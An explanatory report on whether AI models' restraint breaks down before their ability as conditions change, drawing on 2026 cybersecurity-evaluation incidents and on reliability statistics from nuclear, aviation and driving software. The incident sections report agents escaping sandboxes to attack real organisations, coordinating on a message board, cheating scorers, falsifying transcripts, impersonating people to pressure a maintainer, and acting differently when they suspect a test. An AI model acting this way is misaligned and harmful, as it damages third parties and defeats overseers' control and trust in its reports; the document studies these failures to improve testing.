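These figures also don't show whether restraint weakens before ability does. Ability also declines over long exchanges, as Sinha and colleagues found when they had models keep a running total. To compare the two, a researcher could take many harmless conversations of different lengths and end each with either a request the model should refuse or a factual question of fixed difficulty. If refusals fell sharply between the first message and the hundredth while correct answers held steady, restraint would have failed first. Some conversations should also build up to the sensitive request, since a long chat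 about despair may affect a model differently from one about cooking.

### Three incidents in 2026

The most serious evidence from real systems comes from tests of hacking ability. In these tests, testers tell an AI agent to break into a simulated target so that the developer knows what the model could do if someone misused it. In 2026, agents in three sets of tests acted against real organisations or people.

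OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the same attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins by versions of the company's AI model, Claude. *Incident Report* is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

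| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers assumed | Agents could not reach the internet or one another | The model had no internet access | Agents would use the internet only to download tools |
| What happened | Agents found ways to do both | A misconfiguration left the internet open | Agents also used it to target real people and organisations |
| Scale | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
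| Consequence | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Unauthorised access to three organisations | No real-world harm found |

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were attempting a set of 898 hacking tasks in July. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company did not plan to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had left out several safeguards it uses in its products, to measure what the models could do without them.

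The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It warned that its data missed some activity and that it had relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full.

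The agents broke into a well-defended company to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work. Many had already obtained the required answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents had stayed competent enough to carry out a difficult attack that did not even improve their test results.

Goal misgeneralization explains this only in part. In its technical report, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. The developers had therefore misspecified the reward in some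 tasks, and the habits learned there carried over to new ones.

#### Anthropic's three organisations

Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the attack. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, involving three models. The models had their usual safety training but lacked the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

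In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 considered whether its target was real, then decided it was not. The research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic thinks this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

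#### AISI's 122 runs

AISI tested seven models across two versions of a simulated network. It gave them internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). With so few runs, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions could be from about 11% to 35%, even if the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

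In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task by permitted means. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, but agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to target real people, an instruction AISI had not thought clearly necessary for models with safety training.

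### Whether the tests created the danger

All three incidents happened during tests in which the testers had removed protections that customers' versions normally have. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise computer systems during the same kind of task. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Much of the finished product's restraint may therefore come from these surroundings, as expected under the fourth view, and a developer who removes them changes the conditions even if every task stays the same.

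But the tests also took place in conditions that nobody had adequately checked. OpenAI had validated its isolated test environment, but not against agents that could discover unknown flaws in it and share what they found. AISI had allowed internet access for earlier models, judging the risk acceptable, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Ariane 5's engineers had a similar problem when they put old software into a new rocket. In both cases, an assumption that had been reasonable earlier no longer held after one part of the system changed.

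OpenAI describes its incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages between them. The combination looks less surprising given OpenAI's own timeline. By 12 May, an agent in training had left a note asking other agents for a file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to agents using a message board in the same set of hacking tasks, and the responders on duty advised that the run did not need to stop.

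The safeguards could not handle the conditions in July, but the behaviour had already appeared before then. The Patriot failure at Dhahran was similar, because the Army had data showing the fault two weeks before the attack. Developers can sometimes predict failures of restraint, as they can failures of equipment, by following up small cases.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company, a suspiciously neat problem or an obvious scorer. If so, its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use after release, even if the tasks were otherwise identical.

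Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 0.1% of runs that it identifies as tests and in 2% of other runs. If it identifies 90% of tests correctly, the developer will measure a rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

If the model mistakes only 5% of real uses for tests, its rate of unsafe behaviour after release will be about 1.9%, more than six times the 0.29% measured in testing. The developer could run a million more tests and still get 0.29%.

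The Anthropic incidents show the opposite error, in which a model treats the real world as a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and would not be acceptable. That rule was sound, but the model then wrongly decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning failures to give a model the intended goals and values. But it also judged that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model had concluded about its surroundings.

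More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to behave well only when tested. They would also make it harder for the model to tell real systems from simulated ones, and Anthropic points out that a realistic target doesn't prove an exercise has ended. Clear instructions about which systems an agent may touch would help more with this second problem, because the agent could follow them without deciding whether a system was real.

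AISI has been unable to establish when its agents treated their actions as real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. An agent that states in its reasoning that it is in a simulation may be acting on that belief or only using it as an excuse. In two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model recognised that the company was real, then argued that the company must be part of the exercise anyway.

A model that reasons about its scorer may also tamper with the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements can both be true if they refer to different records, but anyone using such transcripts to judge restraint needs to know which records the agent cannot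 alter.

### How much the incident counts show

AISI found no unsanctioned action in 112 of its 122 runs, and Anthropic found its incidents in only about one run in 23,500. Some OpenAI agents showed restraint even in a situation unlike anything their developers had planned. They saw what others were doing on the message board and declined to take part, and one wrote that breaking into Hugging Face's servers was "clearly unethical".

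But these rates depend on which runs are counted. Anthropic reviewed every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of them it may never have come across a real target. Among the six runs that led to a break-in, the model stopped in only one after recognising that the target was real. That fraction is misleading too, because it leaves out any run in which the model noticed the mistake early and left without breaking in. The most useful figure would be how often the model attacked a real system after reaching one, but Anthropic has not said how many runs reached one.

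Similarly, the OpenAI figures don't show how likely an agent working alone would be to attack a company, because the agents persuaded and instructed one another. If the company launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers were about 2% of them, and they were nearly 60% of the 1,200 that used the message board. One agent paused over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". The attackers therefore shouldn't be counted as 700 separate failures, just as the computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage shouldn't be counted as separate faults.

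OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they were allowed more reasoning. This could mean that restraint weakens during a long run. But a constant chance of breaking a rule in each hour would also produce more violations in longer runs, just as a constant error rate makes long tasks fail more often than short ones. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to know, for each successive hour, what share of the agents that had not yet broken a rule went on to break one.

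The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic found its three only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review, and the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. The Irish Times' *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026 under a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. A rise in reports could come from worse behaviour, more use or better monitoring.

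More hopefully, broader training may extend restraint as well as ability. In CoinRun, the agent learned the right goal after training that included a few varied levels, and Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which could reduce the pressure that led so many of its agents to the message board.

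It is not yet clear whether this will be enough. The maze agents needed much more variety than the CoinRun agent, and nobody knows which a language model resembles more. The most active model in AISI's tests, Mythos 5, was newer than Opus 4.7, so newer models do not reliably behave better. Training can also make behaviour worse. In one training run that contributed to OpenAI's research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

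### Measuring ability and restraint together

Researchers could answer the question more directly by measuring safe behaviour and ability in the same model as conditions change. For each condition, they would need one task that tests whether the agent can do the work and a matching task that gives it an incentive to exceed its permissions. The following results are invented.

| Conditions | Tasks completed | Runs within permissions, model A | Runs within permissions, model B |
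|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| New software tools | 85% | 99.8% | 98% |
| New tools and a task with no permitted solution | 0% | 99.5% | 70% |

Model A keeps its restraint in all three conditions. Model B loses some of it while its ability is nearly intact, and much more when it cannot finish the task. The zero in the last row doesn't measure the model's ability, because the task has no permitted solution. Researchers would have to measure ability separately, for example with an equally difficult task that has a permitted solution.

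Testers should also change one condition at a time. The hundredfold reduction OpenAI measured came from changing both the instructions and the surrounding software, so it does not show how much each contributed. A tester could give copies of an agent the same task with and without a clear list of permitted systems, with and without a way to report that the task is impossible, and with the target described as either real or simulated. However it was described, the target would have to be simulated, in a properly sealed environment. If adding a way to report an impossible task removed most of the violations, that would show that the agents' restraint depended on having an acceptable way to stop.

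Investigations of real incidents can help explain causes that such experiments miss. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed and whether it would have done something more severe in other circumstances. METR also wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. More varied examples may close a gap in safety training, but if training rewarded the behaviour, the developer also has to find and correct those rewards, or further training may strengthen the behaviour again.

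## What tests can promise once conditions change

An agent that breaks no rules in 1,000 test runs may still break them occasionally, because 1,000 runs can miss a rare event. Engineers who test nuclear safety software have worked out how much such a record proves, and how much it still proves when conditions change.

### How much a clean record proves

A reactor's protection software waits for a demand, such as a sudden rise in pressure, and must then shut the reactor down. Suppose it fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the demands are independent. The chance of *n* demands without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers find the *n* at which software with *p* = 0.001 would have only a 1% chance of a clean record:

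(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.01

*n* = ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

Passing 4,603 test demands without a failure supports, with 99% confidence, the claim that software fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, because worse software would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all. For a small failure probability *p*, the number of failure-free demands needed is roughly 4.6/*p*, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 demands.

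If testers repeated the test until the software passed, it would eventually pass even if nobody fixed anything. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, therefore ask for a longer test after an early failure. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the corrected version has to handle 5,635 in a row without failing.

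The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, that the testers notice every failure, that one test has no effect on the next and, most importantly, that the tests match the operational profile. Nuclear engineers can often keep one test from affecting the next, because the software restarts from the same state each time. They can also often notice every failure, because the correct response is nearly always to shut down, whereas testers of a chatbot may not even agree on which answers are wrong.

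When testers run the same task repeatedly, they can easily overlook whether the runs are independent. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had language models read official hazard statements for nine chemical substances, ten times each. On the two substances with only one statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 20 runs. If these were 20 independent tests, its failure rate could be as high as 21% at 99% confidence. But if a model always gets a given substance right or always gets it wrong, there were only two tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 90%. This pattern is plausible, because all seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures came from a single substance.

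Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software may be very likely to pass a long series of similar tests even though its failure rate in use is unacceptable.

### When the mix of demands changes

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what can be concluded from failure-free tests when the test profile differs from the operational profile. They divide demands into classes. Class *i* had *n*ᵢ tests and makes up a share *w*ᵢ of real use, and the system fails on a demand in that class with an unknown probability *p*ᵢ. The overall failure probability is the sum of *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ over all classes.

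For 99% confidence, they consider every set of values *p*ᵢ that would have given the clean record at least a 1% chance. All such sets satisfy

Σ *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ ≤ ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6

The worst case puts all the failures into the class with the most use per test, which gives the limit

overall failure probability ≤ 4.6 × the largest value of *w*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ

If the two profiles match, *w*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is 1/*N* for every class, where *N* is the total number of tests, and the limit is 4.6/*N* as before. If they differ, the limit is multiplied by the largest factor by which any class has become more common. The formula slightly overestimates the limit, and more so when the worst class had very few tests.

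For example, suppose 46 of 4,603 tests, or 1%, belong to a rare class, and this class then grows to 20% of use. The new limit is 4.6 × 0.20/46, or about 2 in 100, which is twenty times weaker than 1 in 1,000. The 46 clean tests show only that the rare class fails less than about 10% of the time, which was enough to support the 1 in 1,000 limit only while the class made up 1% of use.

A developer who expects such a change can prepare for it with relatively few extra tests. Raising the number of tests in the rare class from 46 to 921 would add 19% to the total and keep the limit at about 1 in 1,000 even if the class grew to 20% of use. In Bishop and Povyakalo's own example, one of five classes had only 6 of 3,000 tests. If that class became ten percentage points more common, the limit at 95% confidence would rise from 0.1% to about 4%. With 300 extra tests in that class, the worst case would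 be about 0.2%.

If the testers never tried a class of demands, the record is consistent with the system failing on every demand in that class. The following table compares the limits with the failure rates of an invented system, which fails on 0.01% of familiar demands and 0.05% of demands in the new class.

| New class as a share of use | Limit if it had 46 of 4,603 tests | Limit if it had no tests | Actual failure rate |
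|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.010% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.010% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5.1% | 0.012% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 20.1% | 0.018% |

The actual failure rate hardly changes, but the limit for the untested class becomes 200 times weaker. For a customer whose requests all belong to that class, the guarantee disappears. This is the statistical version of what Takada and colleagues call a knowledge-oriented cliff edge, and it is not evidence that harm has risen sharply.

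The limit also assumes that the failure probability within each class stays fixed, which is not true after a concept shift such as the new rule on yoghurt pots. The classes also have to reflect the conditions that change. A developer who sorts cow pictures by breed would not notice that pictures of cows on sand have become more common.

For ordinary software, testers can use the program's code to define the classes. Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* gives the example of a program with two branches of equal length, one of which the tests run only 1% of the time. If real use runs both equally often, the limit on failures rises about 17-fold. It would not rise if the tests had run both equally. This method is less useful for neural networks, because many of them run the same sequence of calculations on every input.

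Developers can also keep adjusting their tests after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring how often each class of demand occurs in use, recalculating the risk, and adding tests where they lower it most. This works only if the developer can recognise a demand's class without knowing the right answer. The classes Tunctürk and colleagues used don't meet this condition, because they sorted substances by their number of official hazard statements, which is part of what the models had to find out.

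### Failures too rare to test for

Regulators expect some aircraft control systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this with 99% confidence, testers would need 4.6 billion hours without a failure. A thousand systems running day and night would take about 525 years to log those hours. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing could not establish reliability at such levels. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) mentions railway signalling requirements a thousand times stricter.

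Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. If human drivers are involved in about one death per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 mph would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. By then the developer would have replaced the software many times, so much of the mileage would apply to old versions.

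Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by designing a system that relies less on its software. The protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware backup could also shut the reactor down. Engineers later tested the software on 5,000 simulated demands, which was enough to support the 1 in 1,000 figure but only about a ninth of the number needed to support 1 in 10,000.

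### Confidence from a safe record

Developers often release a system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate how much confidence accident-free operation justifies. They ask how likely the system is to get through the next period without an accident. Answering this takes much less evidence than proving that the accident rate is extremely low.

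The simplest version of the argument starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. Suppose the developer is 90% sure of this because of how the team built and checked the system, which then runs for a year without an accident. A fault that causes frequent accidents would probably have shown up already, and one that causes an accident once in a thousand years is unlikely to matter soon. The worst possibility is a fault between these two, rare enough to stay hidden for a year but frequent enough to matter soon.

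For the next five years, the worst case is a fault with about a 70% chance of staying hidden for one year. After a clean year, the probability that the system has such a fault is

(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 7%

The fault would have about an 83% chance of causing an accident within the next five years, so the overall risk is about 6%. One year without an accident supports roughly 94% confidence that the next five will also be accident-free, whatever the fault's actual accident rate.

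The result depends heavily on the initial 90%. If the developer were only 50% sure that the system had no dangerous fault, one clean year would support 95% confidence for only about ten more weeks. Bishop and colleagues think high initial confidence is plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, but not generally for the complex machine-learning software that drives a car. They also have a version for systems that probably have some faults but very low accident rates. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this kind of worst-case prediction.

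Growing use shortens the future period that a safe record covers. If use increases tenfold after the first year, five years' worth of operation at the old rate passes in six months. Bishop and colleagues show that with a steadily growing fleet, the same clean record covers a period only about 1.45 times as long as the record itself, instead of five times. Any accident would invalidate this form of the argument.

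A change of conditions has a larger effect, because the calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Suppose the cars move to a city with heavy snow, and the developer is still 90% sure that they have no fault that matters there. The clean year included no driving in snow, so the risk of an accident could be as high as 10% even on the first trip. Ariane 5's engineers faced the same problem when they reused software that had worked on Ariane 4.

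The old record can still count as evidence if the developer shows that the change makes the system no less safe. A car that drives the same streets at half the speed might qualify. Showing this for an updated language model is much harder, since an update that improves most answers can make others worse.

### Testing past the intended limit

Developers can also look directly for the conditions under which a system fails. After the Fukushima accident, the European Union had operators carry out "stress tests" of their nuclear plants. Engineers considered floods, earthquakes and power losses more severe than the plants were designed to withstand, and worked out at what point each plant would lose essential functions. They did this mostly by calculation, because they couldn't safely test a working reactor by flooding it.

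AI developers can often test the real software past its limits without destroying anything. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes more than 740 tests of driving systems, some of them in a real vehicle with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare. The researchers tested each of these conditions three times. Even three successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence, so tests like these are much better at finding a weakness than at ruling one out.

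Testing past the limit works best when somebody has already thought of the condition to vary. Nuclear engineers know that water rises, so they can test for higher floods. But a tester who gradually makes pictures darker would learn nothing about what happens when a coin moves to another part of a game level.

### Staying inside the limit

A developer can instead restrict a system to an operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for. This helps keep the operational profile close to the test profile. For example, a bank could limit its chatbot to questions about opening hours and lost cards, and test it thoroughly on those subjects. Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of any claim about a system's safety, so a claim about a larger domain needs new evidence.

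The restriction means that customers with other questions have to go elsewhere, and a competitor with fewer restrictions may look more useful. It also doesn't prevent concept shift inside the domain, for example when the bank changes its procedure for lost cards.

A single limit may also be too crude. *When and How Severely* (2026) proposes separate limits for different driving scenarios when a car's sensors deteriorate. At the same speed, a blurred camera might be tolerable on an empty straight road but dangerous near a school.

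### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system that cannot stay within its tested conditions may be able to detect when it has left them and hand over to something safer. Suppose 5% of inputs belong to an untested class, and a detector catches 95% of these. Only 0.25% of all inputs would then be from this class and undetected, and the 99% limit in the earlier example would fall from 5.1% to about 0.35%. But the developer cannot measure the catch rate on a class nobody has thought of. The 95% would have to be measured on other unfamiliar inputs, and those in the untested class may be harder to detect.

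*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested a related method, in which a language model declines to answer when it is too uncertain. The developer chooses the cut-off using a sample of questions with known answers, so that the average risk, a measure of error, stays below a target. When the researchers made high-risk questions up to three times as common, the share of experimental settings that missed the target rose from 8% to 56%. With a version that adjusts the cut-off as it receives feedback, the share stayed below 12%.

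Neither version worked well on entirely new datasets. With a target risk of 10%, both missed the target in 14 of 16 runs. The models' average risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so there were too few good answers for any cut-off to select. In the few successful runs, detection kept the system safe by having it decline to answer almost everything, which made it nearly useless.

Agents are also poor at judging their own work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models after each task how confident they were. Recent models' confidence was closer to their average success rate than older models' confidence was. But on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. A company that has people check only low-confidence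 answers would miss many of these failures.

Some dangerous inputs look normal. Hodge and colleagues mention a program designed for temperatures in Celsius that receives them in Fahrenheit. It would treat a reading of 30 as a warm day when water on the road is freezing, and a detector that checks for unusual numbers would not flag it.

Detection also helps only if the system can do something safer. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that supervises a driving model and can take over with a manoeuvre from a fixed set. In simulation it nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, and its benefits were larger on unfamiliar routes, where the original models crashed more often. But sometimes it found no acceptable manoeuvre and stopped the car.

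Stopping can do harm. A system that controls a patient's breathing would harm the patient by stopping, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records may leave doctors with only half of them, so its developer may need to divide the work into reversible steps.

### A study that would separate the views

Most of the experiments described earlier measured errors rather than harm, and the two can change by very different amounts. A small error in position, for example, can make a car hit a cyclist it would otherwise have passed. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that two driving models stayed close to the intended path when the researchers corrupted their sensor data, but a relative measure of their collisions rose to about 908% in extreme weather.

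Average error also says little about the worst errors. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*

*N* is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, and *b* describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. If *b* is 1, errors three steps more severe are 1,000 times rarer. If *b* is 0.5, they are only about 32 times rarer. Of the 210 pairs among 21 models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of *b*. These figures are based on human ratings of severity, and the researchers found far fewer such pairs in checks that used language models as judges.

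A better study could use an agent that handles refunds for a simulated shop. Before running it, the researchers would choose several kinds of change, such as vaguer requests, longer customer histories and more frequent software faults, and set five levels of each. They would also include changes with no natural scale, such as a new refund rule. Setting the levels in advance would prevent the researchers from later picking whichever scale makes the shift in results look most sudden or most gradual.

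For each task, they would record whether the agent made an error, whether anyone caught it, and how much money the shop or customer lost. *R-BED* (2026) similarly separates failure, the step from failure to harm, and severity, and notes that each needs its own evidence. For example, the researchers could measure how many errors get through by inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would report losses in bands, such as under £10, £10 to £1,000 and over £1,000.

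They would also run each condition with a low and a high spending limit, and with and without human review. The four views predict different results:

| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Losses jump between two levels, and the jump is just as large when the researchers add levels in between |
| Gradual | Errors and losses rise a little at each level, for most kinds of change |
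| Software faults | A few specific triggers cause most failures, and the level predicts little |
| Connections | The spending limit and the reviewers affect losses much more than the level does |

More than one view could turn out to be right. Errors might rise gradually while losses jump because the reviewers run out of time.

The main obstacle is the number of tasks needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the overall error rate from 5% to 10%, the researchers would need about 430 independent tasks at each level. For the same chance of detecting a rise in severe errors from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would need about 23,500. They could reduce this number by concentrating on tasks where severe errors are more likely, but they would have to weight the results by how common those tasks are in real use. The agent might also behave differently if it recognised the shop as a simulation.

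### The closest existing data

Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents by running each task five times, rewording instructions, causing software faults and changing the format of the agents' tools. In customer-service tasks, they also graded rule violations as low, medium or high severity. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Because an average can hide a rare disaster, the researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score.

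However, they tested each kind of disturbance at only one strength and measured its effect on accuracy rather than harm, so their results cannot show how harm changes as a disturbance gets stronger. They also had only 26 customer-service tasks. Even if a model committed no severe violations in all 130 runs, its true violation rate could be as high as 3.5% at 99% confidence, or 16% if repeated runs of the same task always had the same outcome.

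*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested models on tasks whose instructions were changed at levels chosen in advance. The first level used synonyms and reordered instructions, and the second used distracting details and corrections. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 96.9% of tasks without these changes and 88.1% at the second level, so its failures nearly quadrupled. The experiment had only 20 tasks, used models that are now old, and measured success but not loss. For driving, *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides video clips with 12 kinds of damage at five preset levels. Researchers could combine these clips with a measure of collisions.

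Records of real incidents have the opposite weakness, since they describe harm but not the conditions in which developers tested the system. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury and financial loss. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents and sorts them by whether someone used the system as intended or misused it. A driverless taxi in its first snowstorm would count as intended use, even if its developer had tested it only in dry weather.

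These collections of incident reports also don't count uses without an incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating that number separately. To compare harm inside and outside the tested conditions, researchers would need to know how much use took place in each. Developers have much of this information in their test plans and usage logs, but incident reports rarely include it.
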